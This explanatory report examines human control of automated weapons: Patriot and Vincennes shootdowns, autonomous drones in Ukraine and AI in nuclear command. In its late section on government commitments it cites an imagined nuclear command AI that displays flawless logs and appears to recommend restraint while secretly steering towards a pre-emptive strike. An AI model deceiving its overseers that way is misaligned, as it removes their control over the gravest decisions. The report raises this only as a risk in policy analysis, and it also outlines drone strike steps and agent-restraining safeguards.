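After that incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would then fire automatically. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to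 home in on a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

The commanders had added a human check, but it depended on everyone knowing what the machine would do next. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In the third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the fighter attacked a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Americans in the aircraft had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented the attack, because people made that mistake.

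After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave people firm control over every shot but made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, because permission could rarely arrive in time. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

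### How rare errors produce many false alarms

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. Suppose that Patriot recognised every hostile missile but wrongly marked one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a threat. That rate is hypothetical, but the result shows how demanding the task was:

| Friendly sorties wrongly marked | Friendly aircraft marked | Hostile missiles marked | Share of alarms that are false |
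|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Even if a machine correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights, almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft, because there were so many of them. In the actual war, Patriot units fired in eleven engagements, and two of these destroyed friendly aircraft.

The real task was even harder, because one aircraft could fly past several batteries. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 batteries and put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of the 41,000 sorties had passed every battery, there would have been about 2.5 million chances of a mistake (41,000 × 60). On that generous count, fewer than one in a million ended in a shootdown.

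If a supervisor reviews each alarm in the 1-in-10,000 case and misjudges 10% of both friendly aircraft and missiles, the supervisor saves 3.7 of the 4.1 aircraft but also stops 0.9 of the nine shots at real missiles. A supervisor who has no time and guesses saves about two aircraft and lets four or five missiles through. Commanders in Iraq feared chemical warheads, so their preference for automatic fire was more reasonable than it looked after the shootdowns.

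The same machine would do much better in a heavier attack. If an enemy fired 400 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties, it would produce 400 true alarms and, on average, 0.1 false ones. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation and its crews' training suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more operator control, better communication between air defence systems, and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

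### The Vincennes and accurate data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship, one of the first with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and then reported that it was descending when it was climbing.

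In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member responsible for tactical information then reported that it was descending, and the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. At that point the aircraft was above 13,000 feet. Three other members of the watch supported the report, though perhaps not independently, and the investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the mistaken report.

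The F-14 label probably came from an operator's IFF mistake, which the equipment's design made easy to make. The range setting did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, and the operator queried the contact with it still set to the area around the airfield. The reply used a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but it may have come from another plane.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not recognise this. Crowe contradicts them, noting that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft and that people still had to judge that themselves. Aegis had the right altitude, but it could not have shown the captain that his target was an airliner.

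Crowe also doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching, did not answer warnings and was close enough to attack. He was not impartial, since his first public account had wrongly described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Still, a captain with a few minutes to decide during a gunfight might have fired even on correct information.

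People made the decisions on the *Vincennes*, as the Navy preferred. Its procedures had several qualified sailors identify a track, even when Aegis could do this automatically. This makes a shootdown caused by a false track less likely, because people have more opportunities to object, but it also gives them more opportunities to introduce errors and pass them on. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the *Vincennes* and Patriot alongside two later cases, the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

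### Automation bias and the "ironies of automation"

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead someone to follow a wrong instruction, or to do nothing about a danger because no alarm has sounded. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the first kind of error, but the Army had encouraged it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the default automatic mode, training that relied on rote drills, and the confidence that followed the 1991 war.

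The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a more reliable machine can leave its supervisor less able to step in. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They also lose the skills needed to take over, because the machine does the work that kept them in practice.

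In 2003, 60 Patriot batteries were responsible for two wrongful shootdowns in 30 days, or one for every 900 days that a battery was at war. A crew would have to fight for about two and a half years, on average, to be involved in one. If engineers made the system ten times more reliable, the average would rise to 25 years, and hardly any operator would know from experience what a false track looks like. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

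Civil aviation has the same difficulty. In 2009 ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Pilots seldom had to deal with stalls because automation had made them uncommon. Lost skill was only part of the explanation, since the crew also faced a confusing flurry of alarms.

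Experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Experience does not reliably prevent these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

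Hawley concludes from Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. For about 20 years, American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. People sometimes catch a machine's mistake, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983, but having someone at the console does not guarantee that they will.

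### Can training, displays and rules restore control?

A common reply is that the Army trained its crews badly and set up Patriot for the wrong war, and that both faults can be fixed. Hawley agrees with much of this and does not oppose automated air defence. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, practise on difficult cases, and stay in the job long enough to become experts.

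The best recent evidence for training comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answers.

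In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

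Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public (45.1%). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right. The figure is hard to interpret, however. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Some of the "rejections" may therefore be cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

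The lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a Patriot battery. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and the public took the test three years earlier, before AI chatbots were common. The AI was also wrong in about half the cases. A Patriot crew sees a machine that is right almost every time, and Lyell and Coiera found more bias under those conditions. The experiment also could not measure whether cadets would notice a danger the AI had missed.

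The Army's changes after 2003 had mixed results. It added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley contrasts this with aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines, whose crews stay alert to small signs of trouble. To achieve this, these organisations often had to build their own subcultures, sometimes in conflict with the rest of their service.

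Better displays can prevent particular mistakes. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe recommended studying whether the ship's large screen could show "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, so that the crew would not have to work it out from changing numbers. This would address the altitude error, though it would not identify an airliner.

People have more control when they set rules and settings in advance, because they can choose them without time pressure. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people have most control over an autonomous weapon while they are designing and testing it, and that they should exercise it throughout the weapon's life. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, recommends certification before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Tornado case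 supports this, because someone could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries before the crew had to make any decision.

The Pentagon's way of buying weapons makes early control difficult. Hawley describes a process in which officials fix the requirements at the start and do most of the serious testing near the end, when little time or money is left for redesign. Early control also depends on people foreseeing the conditions of the next war. Patriot's designers built its automatic mode for a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq used it beneath thousands of friendly aircraft.

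## Attack drones in Ukraine that finish the strike alone

A Patriot crew can abort a missile after launch because the crew stays in contact with it. The pilot of a small attack drone often loses contact just before the strike because the enemy jams the radio link. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia have responded by letting the drone complete the attack without a pilot.

The most detailed study of attack drones in Ukraine that finish the strike alone is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Much of the study concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera.

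### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

Jamming means broadcasting strong radio signals on the frequencies that carry a drone's commands, video or satellite positioning. Russian units put portable jammers, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, around valuable equipment and use larger ones for wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills and buildings can block the drones' signals.

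A portable jammer cuts the drone's link to its pilot during the final approach, when steering matters most. A drone that needs a pilot will then probably crash or miss, but one that can steer itself can carry on. Engineers could keep a person in control by programming drones to turn back whenever they lost contact, but then an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack.

The argument for autonomy as a response to jamming differs from the one for automating air defence. A Patriot crew may have no time to decide, whereas a drone pilot may have already decided but be unable to send the command. The argument is also limited, because some pilots control drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, and some drones switch frequency when theirs is jammed. Most importantly, losing the link near the target justifies letting the drone steer itself to a target that a person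 has chosen. Losing the link justifies letting the drone choose the target only if it happens before anyone has found one.

### From lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, is the software that steers the drone through this final approach. CSIS describes two widely used products, the VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law that costs about $50 to $100. A strike with the VGI-9 goes roughly as follows:

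1. The operator enters a PIN code to activate targeting for the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use this function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches a display of signal quality. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it.
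4. The onboard computer takes over the flying and keeps the drone pointed at the target, even if the target moves.
5. The drone dives and hits the target. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the course slightly.

The Fourth Law's module uses two algorithms for step 4, one to track the target and one to fly the drone. A neural network, a program trained on example images, repeatedly redraws the target's outline.

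Once the drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody can stop it. Suppose a pilot locks on from 1 km away and the drone flies at 100 km/h. It covers the first 700 metres in about 25 seconds, while the pilot can still watch and correct it. Then it enters a jammer's 300-metre radius, and nobody can intervene for the last 11 seconds, even if a civilian walks up to the target. The pilot may be unable to call off the strike even before the jamming starts, since CSIS mentions only small corrections after lock-on and no command to abort.

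The operator is therefore in the loop when choosing the target but not at the end of the strike. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's categories because an operator selected the target.

### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. On average, a unit then needs one to two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

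These figures come from interviews rather than trials. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell the equipment. Units may also have used their guided drones on easier targets, which would inflate the difference. "Success" means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a strike on a tank can count as a success even if the tank survives.

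The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, according to the same study, so the software would raise their success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit seems to come from replacing a scarce skill. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### What was in use by late 2026

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The technology had spread by August 2026, when Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that many of the country's drones could keep pursuing a target after losing contact. People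 still chose most of the targets, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of his interview with Business Insider.

The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software chose the exact target there, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

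The investigators found no antennas on the drones, and none of the half-dozen aircraft in the group was transmitting radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering them, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software is better evidence that the drones selected their own targets. Officials said the code on the drone's unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer showed which types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

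Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs of two other drones. Meduza (2026) pointed out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence is fairly strong, but most of it comes from one side in the war.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reported a claim by the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy that in 2024 his company's drones flew to the front in "Terminator Mode" and killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. He said the company had not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly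 Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. The drones sent back no video, so evidence of the deaths would have to come from another source.

The "Army of Robots" is a plan that Fedorov announced as a private initiative on 26 September 2026, two months after President Zelenskyy dismissed him. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within twelve, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. NDTV (2026) reported that the initiative's website calls for "full autonomy", but its promotional video describes people controlling the robots from a safe distance.

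An assault without infantry can involve little autonomy. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. CSIS found that people operated all of them remotely.

### Kargu-2 and the problem of proof

An earlier case from Libya shows how little a description of a weapon can prove. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli the year before, when forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar retreated from troops of the UN-backed government. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions had hunted down the retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link, which it called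 "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. But the panel's wording allows other readings:

- It lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or", so the Kargu-2 may not have made any particular strike.
- It describes what the weapons could do, not which mode their operators used. An operator can fly a Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself, as ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes.
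- It reports "significant casualties" from all the drones together. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that it does not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

The manufacturer's statements conflict, so they do not settle the matter. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM had said the Kargu used machine learning "to select and engage targets". A company may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to sell it and play it down under scrutiny from a UN panel.

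To prove that a Kargu-2 acted alone, an investigator would need a record of its mode at the time, such as a flight log or a recording of nearby radio traffic. The Zaporizhzhia investigators had such evidence, partly because the Russian computer was unencrypted, but they may not have it in future cases. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it. This encryption would also make it harder to find out who or what chose a target.

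### Limits on target type, area and time

This kind of drone has a lot of autonomy but very little capability. Its software recognises some objects and steers the drone towards them. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not have taken over a military network and nobody could recall it.

People therefore have to exercise control before launch, by limiting what the drone may attack, where it may search and for how long. To see how much area and time matter, suppose that one civilian lorry enters each square kilometre of a zone every ten hours, and that a drone mistakes 5% of the civilian lorries it sees for military trucks. Assume too that the drone sees every lorry and finds no real target first.

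| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 km² | 20 km² |
| Search time | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Civilian lorries it sees, on average | 0.017 | 4 |
| Chance of a mistaken attack | about 0.08% | about 18% |

Loose limits make a mistaken attack more than 200 times as likely, even though the recognition software is equally accurate in both cases. In Kokhanovskyy's account of his own test, the area was almost the only limit: "Everything it sees will be killed." Such a limit does not protect civilians who are inside the area.

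Limits on target type depend on the drone recognising targets correctly, which an enemy will try to prevent. Both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse the drones. Limits on area depend on accurate navigation. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Time limits are the most dependable because the battery runs out even if the software fails.

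In Zaporizhzhia, operators chose a petrol station in the city as the target. They had apparently limited the drone to a narrow target type and a single location, and it made one short attack. Three people died anyway, because the drone failed to clear a building near the station and hit its wall. The limits did not cover navigation errors, and they could not protect civilians from the operators' choice of target.

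### Swarms and orders from a general-purpose model

In a true swarm, drones communicate, divide tasks and adapt to one another. CSIS found only small experiments of this kind in Ukraine in early 2025. The drones over Zaporizhzhia flew as a group, but without radio they probably could not coordinate like this.

Coordination would weaken the limits that work for a single drone. Suppose 20 drones each have a 5% chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. If they judge separately, on average one makes the mistake. If they all accept the first drone's label, 95% of the time none attacks the bus, but 5% of the time all 20 do. The average number of mistaken attacks is the same, but sharing a label makes an attack by all 20 far more likely. An enemy can also jam the links between a swarm's drones, so the argument for autonomy based on lost communications counts against swarms that depend on constant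 contact.

It would be a bigger change if a general-purpose model gave the orders, because the system setting the limits would be far more capable than the drone. In the Ukrainian systems that CSIS describes, people still give the orders. Software called Griselda extracts reports of enemy positions from chat messages and intercepted calls, and operators then fly drones there to check. For one long-range strike drone, analysts write a 15-to-20-page plan that covers the mission minute by minute.

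An AI agent that took over both jobs could choose the zone, target type and duration for hundreds of drones at once. Each drone might obey its limits while the agent sent all of them to the wrong town. The limits would still restrain the agent if people set the maximum zone and flight time in the drone itself, where the agent could not change them. The VGI-9's PIN code could also restrain an agent, although its makers meant it to stop enemy soldiers. If only a person knows the code and must enter it before each flight, an agent can plan a strike but cannot activate the drone's targeting.

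## Nuclear command, where states have drawn a line

Nuclear forces have long used a safeguard similar to the drone's PIN code. American missile crews cannot launch without codes from higher command, so no crew can start a war on its own. Several governments have also promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these promises cover some parts of nuclear command much better than others.

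### From warning to launch

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles, and computers raise the alarm | Watch the displays and check the equipment |
| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Carry the conference call and display prepared options | The leader decides (in the United States, the president alone) |
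| Transmission | Encrypt and relay the order | Send the order and check that it is genuine |
| Launch | Guide the missile once it is in the air | Turn the keys, with at least two people acting together |

Automation is heaviest at the two ends. Nobody steers a long-range nuclear missile, and unlike a Patriot crew, nobody can abort it in flight.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take 15 or less. If warning and assessment take five minutes, and sending the order and launching take another five, a leader who wants to fire before the missiles land has about 20 minutes to decide in the first case and five or less in the second.

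This shortage of time makes AI attractive for warning and assessment. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and forces of all its services relies on AI to interpret incoming data faster, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into the same system. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Governments keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far this integration has gone.

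Using one AI model to combine satellite and radar warnings could unintentionally remove the safeguard of having two independent systems. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same night about once in a million nights, or once in 2,700 years. If a single AI model combines the two feeds and misreads them on one night in 10,000, officers will see a convincing false attack about once in 27 years.

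### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Procedure required Petrov to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

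Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the ground radars showed nothing, and he did not trust a system that the military had rushed into service. He also admitted that he had not been certain.

Petrov had no authority to launch a nuclear strike, although accounts sometimes imply that he himself held one back. His report would have gone to his superiors, who would have had a few minutes to decide, and nobody knows what they would have chosen.

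His reasoning was sound. If the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, an alarm would be 100 times more likely to be false than real. If false alarms usually show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would begin that way, an alarm showing a few missiles would be 10,000 times more likely to be false. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack on a given night might be as high as one in 1,000, and the same alarm would then be 100 times more likely to be false.

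A computer could have done this sum too, so the Petrov episode does not prove that only a person could have rejected the alarm. But someone would have had to program the right considerations in advance. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's rule about the number of missiles would not have caught this error. American officers recognised it because they checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

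### Perimeter and the people it kept

The Soviet Union also worried that an attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its answer was Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on it, and from Western writers who interviewed him and his colleagues, such as David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The accounts differ in detail, but they generally give three conditions for activation:

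- The leadership had switched the system on during a crisis.
- Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground shock indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
- The communication links to the General Staff had gone dead.

If all three held, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to surviving nuclear forces while flying over the country. The popular name "Dead Hand" better fits a version without the officers, which Hoffman reported that Soviet planners had considered but rejected.

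The officers kept the final decision but would have had little to base it on. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they would have depended on information from their equipment, and they would have had nobody to consult. They could still have stopped the launch by refusing.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether an alarm is real, rather than having to act on the warning for fear of losing everything in the first minutes. This is a serious argument for limited automation that gives people more time to decide. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still in service.

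### The case for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact to the point where a president might be unable to respond. They proposed a more automatic, AI-based system with responses chosen in advance, which would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces.

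They are right about the timing in the worst case. If a stealthy missile appears on radar eight minutes before it hits Washington, and warning, assessment, transmission and launch take ten minutes, the president has no time to decide. Under their plan the president would make the choice earlier, in peacetime and without panic. But the president would also have to foresee the circumstances, something the people who set up Patriot for the invasion of Iraq failed to do.

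Luke O'Brien rejected the idea a few weeks later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). The main objection to an automatic response is that retaliation does not have to be fast. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could strike back hours or days later, as long as someone with authority was alive and could reach them. Better-protected communications and a clear line of succession would achieve that without giving software the decision. A few officers in a protected bunker would also deter an enemy from gambling on killing the leadership first, which Lowther and McGiffin feared might happen.

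Another objection is that no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so designers would have to train and test the system on simulations, as Wiener expected for machines that learn war. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly favoured military AI, but said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

An error also has worse consequences when retaliation is automatic. If people assessed the alarm first, a false one would usually frighten them without starting a war. If the combined warning system in the earlier example triggered retaliation automatically, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once in 27 years. Enabling automatic retaliation only in crises, for ten nights a year, would reduce that to about once in 1,000 years, provided that crises did not make errors more likely.

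### What governments have promised

The official commitments rule out a fully automatic response. Three date from 2022: the American Nuclear Posture Review, the British defence ministry's AI policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and a joint American, British and French paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Presidents Biden and Xi issued a statement in November 2024, and Congress added a statement of policy to the defence authorisation act for 2025.

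| Text | Operative words | Stages clearly covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | All five, for "critical" actions |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | All five, for "critical" actions |
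| British AI policy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Decision |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Transmission and launch |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |

The posture review and the joint paper make the broadest commitments because they include the word "informing", which extends human control to warning and assessment. But neither defines which actions are critical or what the human must do, so an analyst who reads an AI summary and forwards it to the president without ever seeing the satellite data counts as in the loop.

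Britain's policy expressly allows for AI in its strategic systems, and its promise is about who commands the weapons. The American act covers how orders are carried out, where people must authenticate them and turn keys. It also states how AI "should" affect nuclear safeguards, which is weaker than a ban. The Biden-Xi statement is the only one of the five that includes China, and it has the narrowest wording.

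The five texts leave room for AI advice before the decision. Suppose a president has four minutes left to decide, and software estimates a 95% chance of an attack, lists three responses and recommends one. A person checks the summary, the president chooses, and officers send the order and turn the keys. All five texts allow this, but automation bias could lead the president to accept a recommendation that nobody has had time to examine.

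War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) raises the same worry about AI that proposes courses of action or analyses intelligence. It cites a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* imagines a nuclear command system that displays flawless authentication logs and appears to recommend restraint, while it discounts an ally's confirmation and works towards recommending a pre-emptive strike. No one has reported such a system, but the scenario shows why checking the final order is not enough.

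Even the narrow wording of the Biden-Xi sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing meant that China had to depart from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

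Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) observed that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Other limits on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the non-proliferation treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document.

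Before President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, participants in a long-running US-China expert dialogue proposed going further than the 2024 statement. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted to explicitly ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked the two countries to agree on a definition of meaningful human control, so that they could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* contains these proposals, which neither government has endorsed.

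These proposals address a danger that the promises about launch decisions do not cover. An AI agent that broke into a nuclear command network could cause a crisis without ordering a launch. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion or lost control of its software.

At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. In its account of the summit, the United States also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. China, in its own account, affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control", a phrase that does not mention nuclear weapons. The summit produced no formal AI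 agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

War on the Rocks describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, with no enforcement or verification. They are modelled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline could help if an AI system did something its owners did not intend, but it would not prevent either country from using AI to assess an attack. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that on 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established and said he expected it to cover testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

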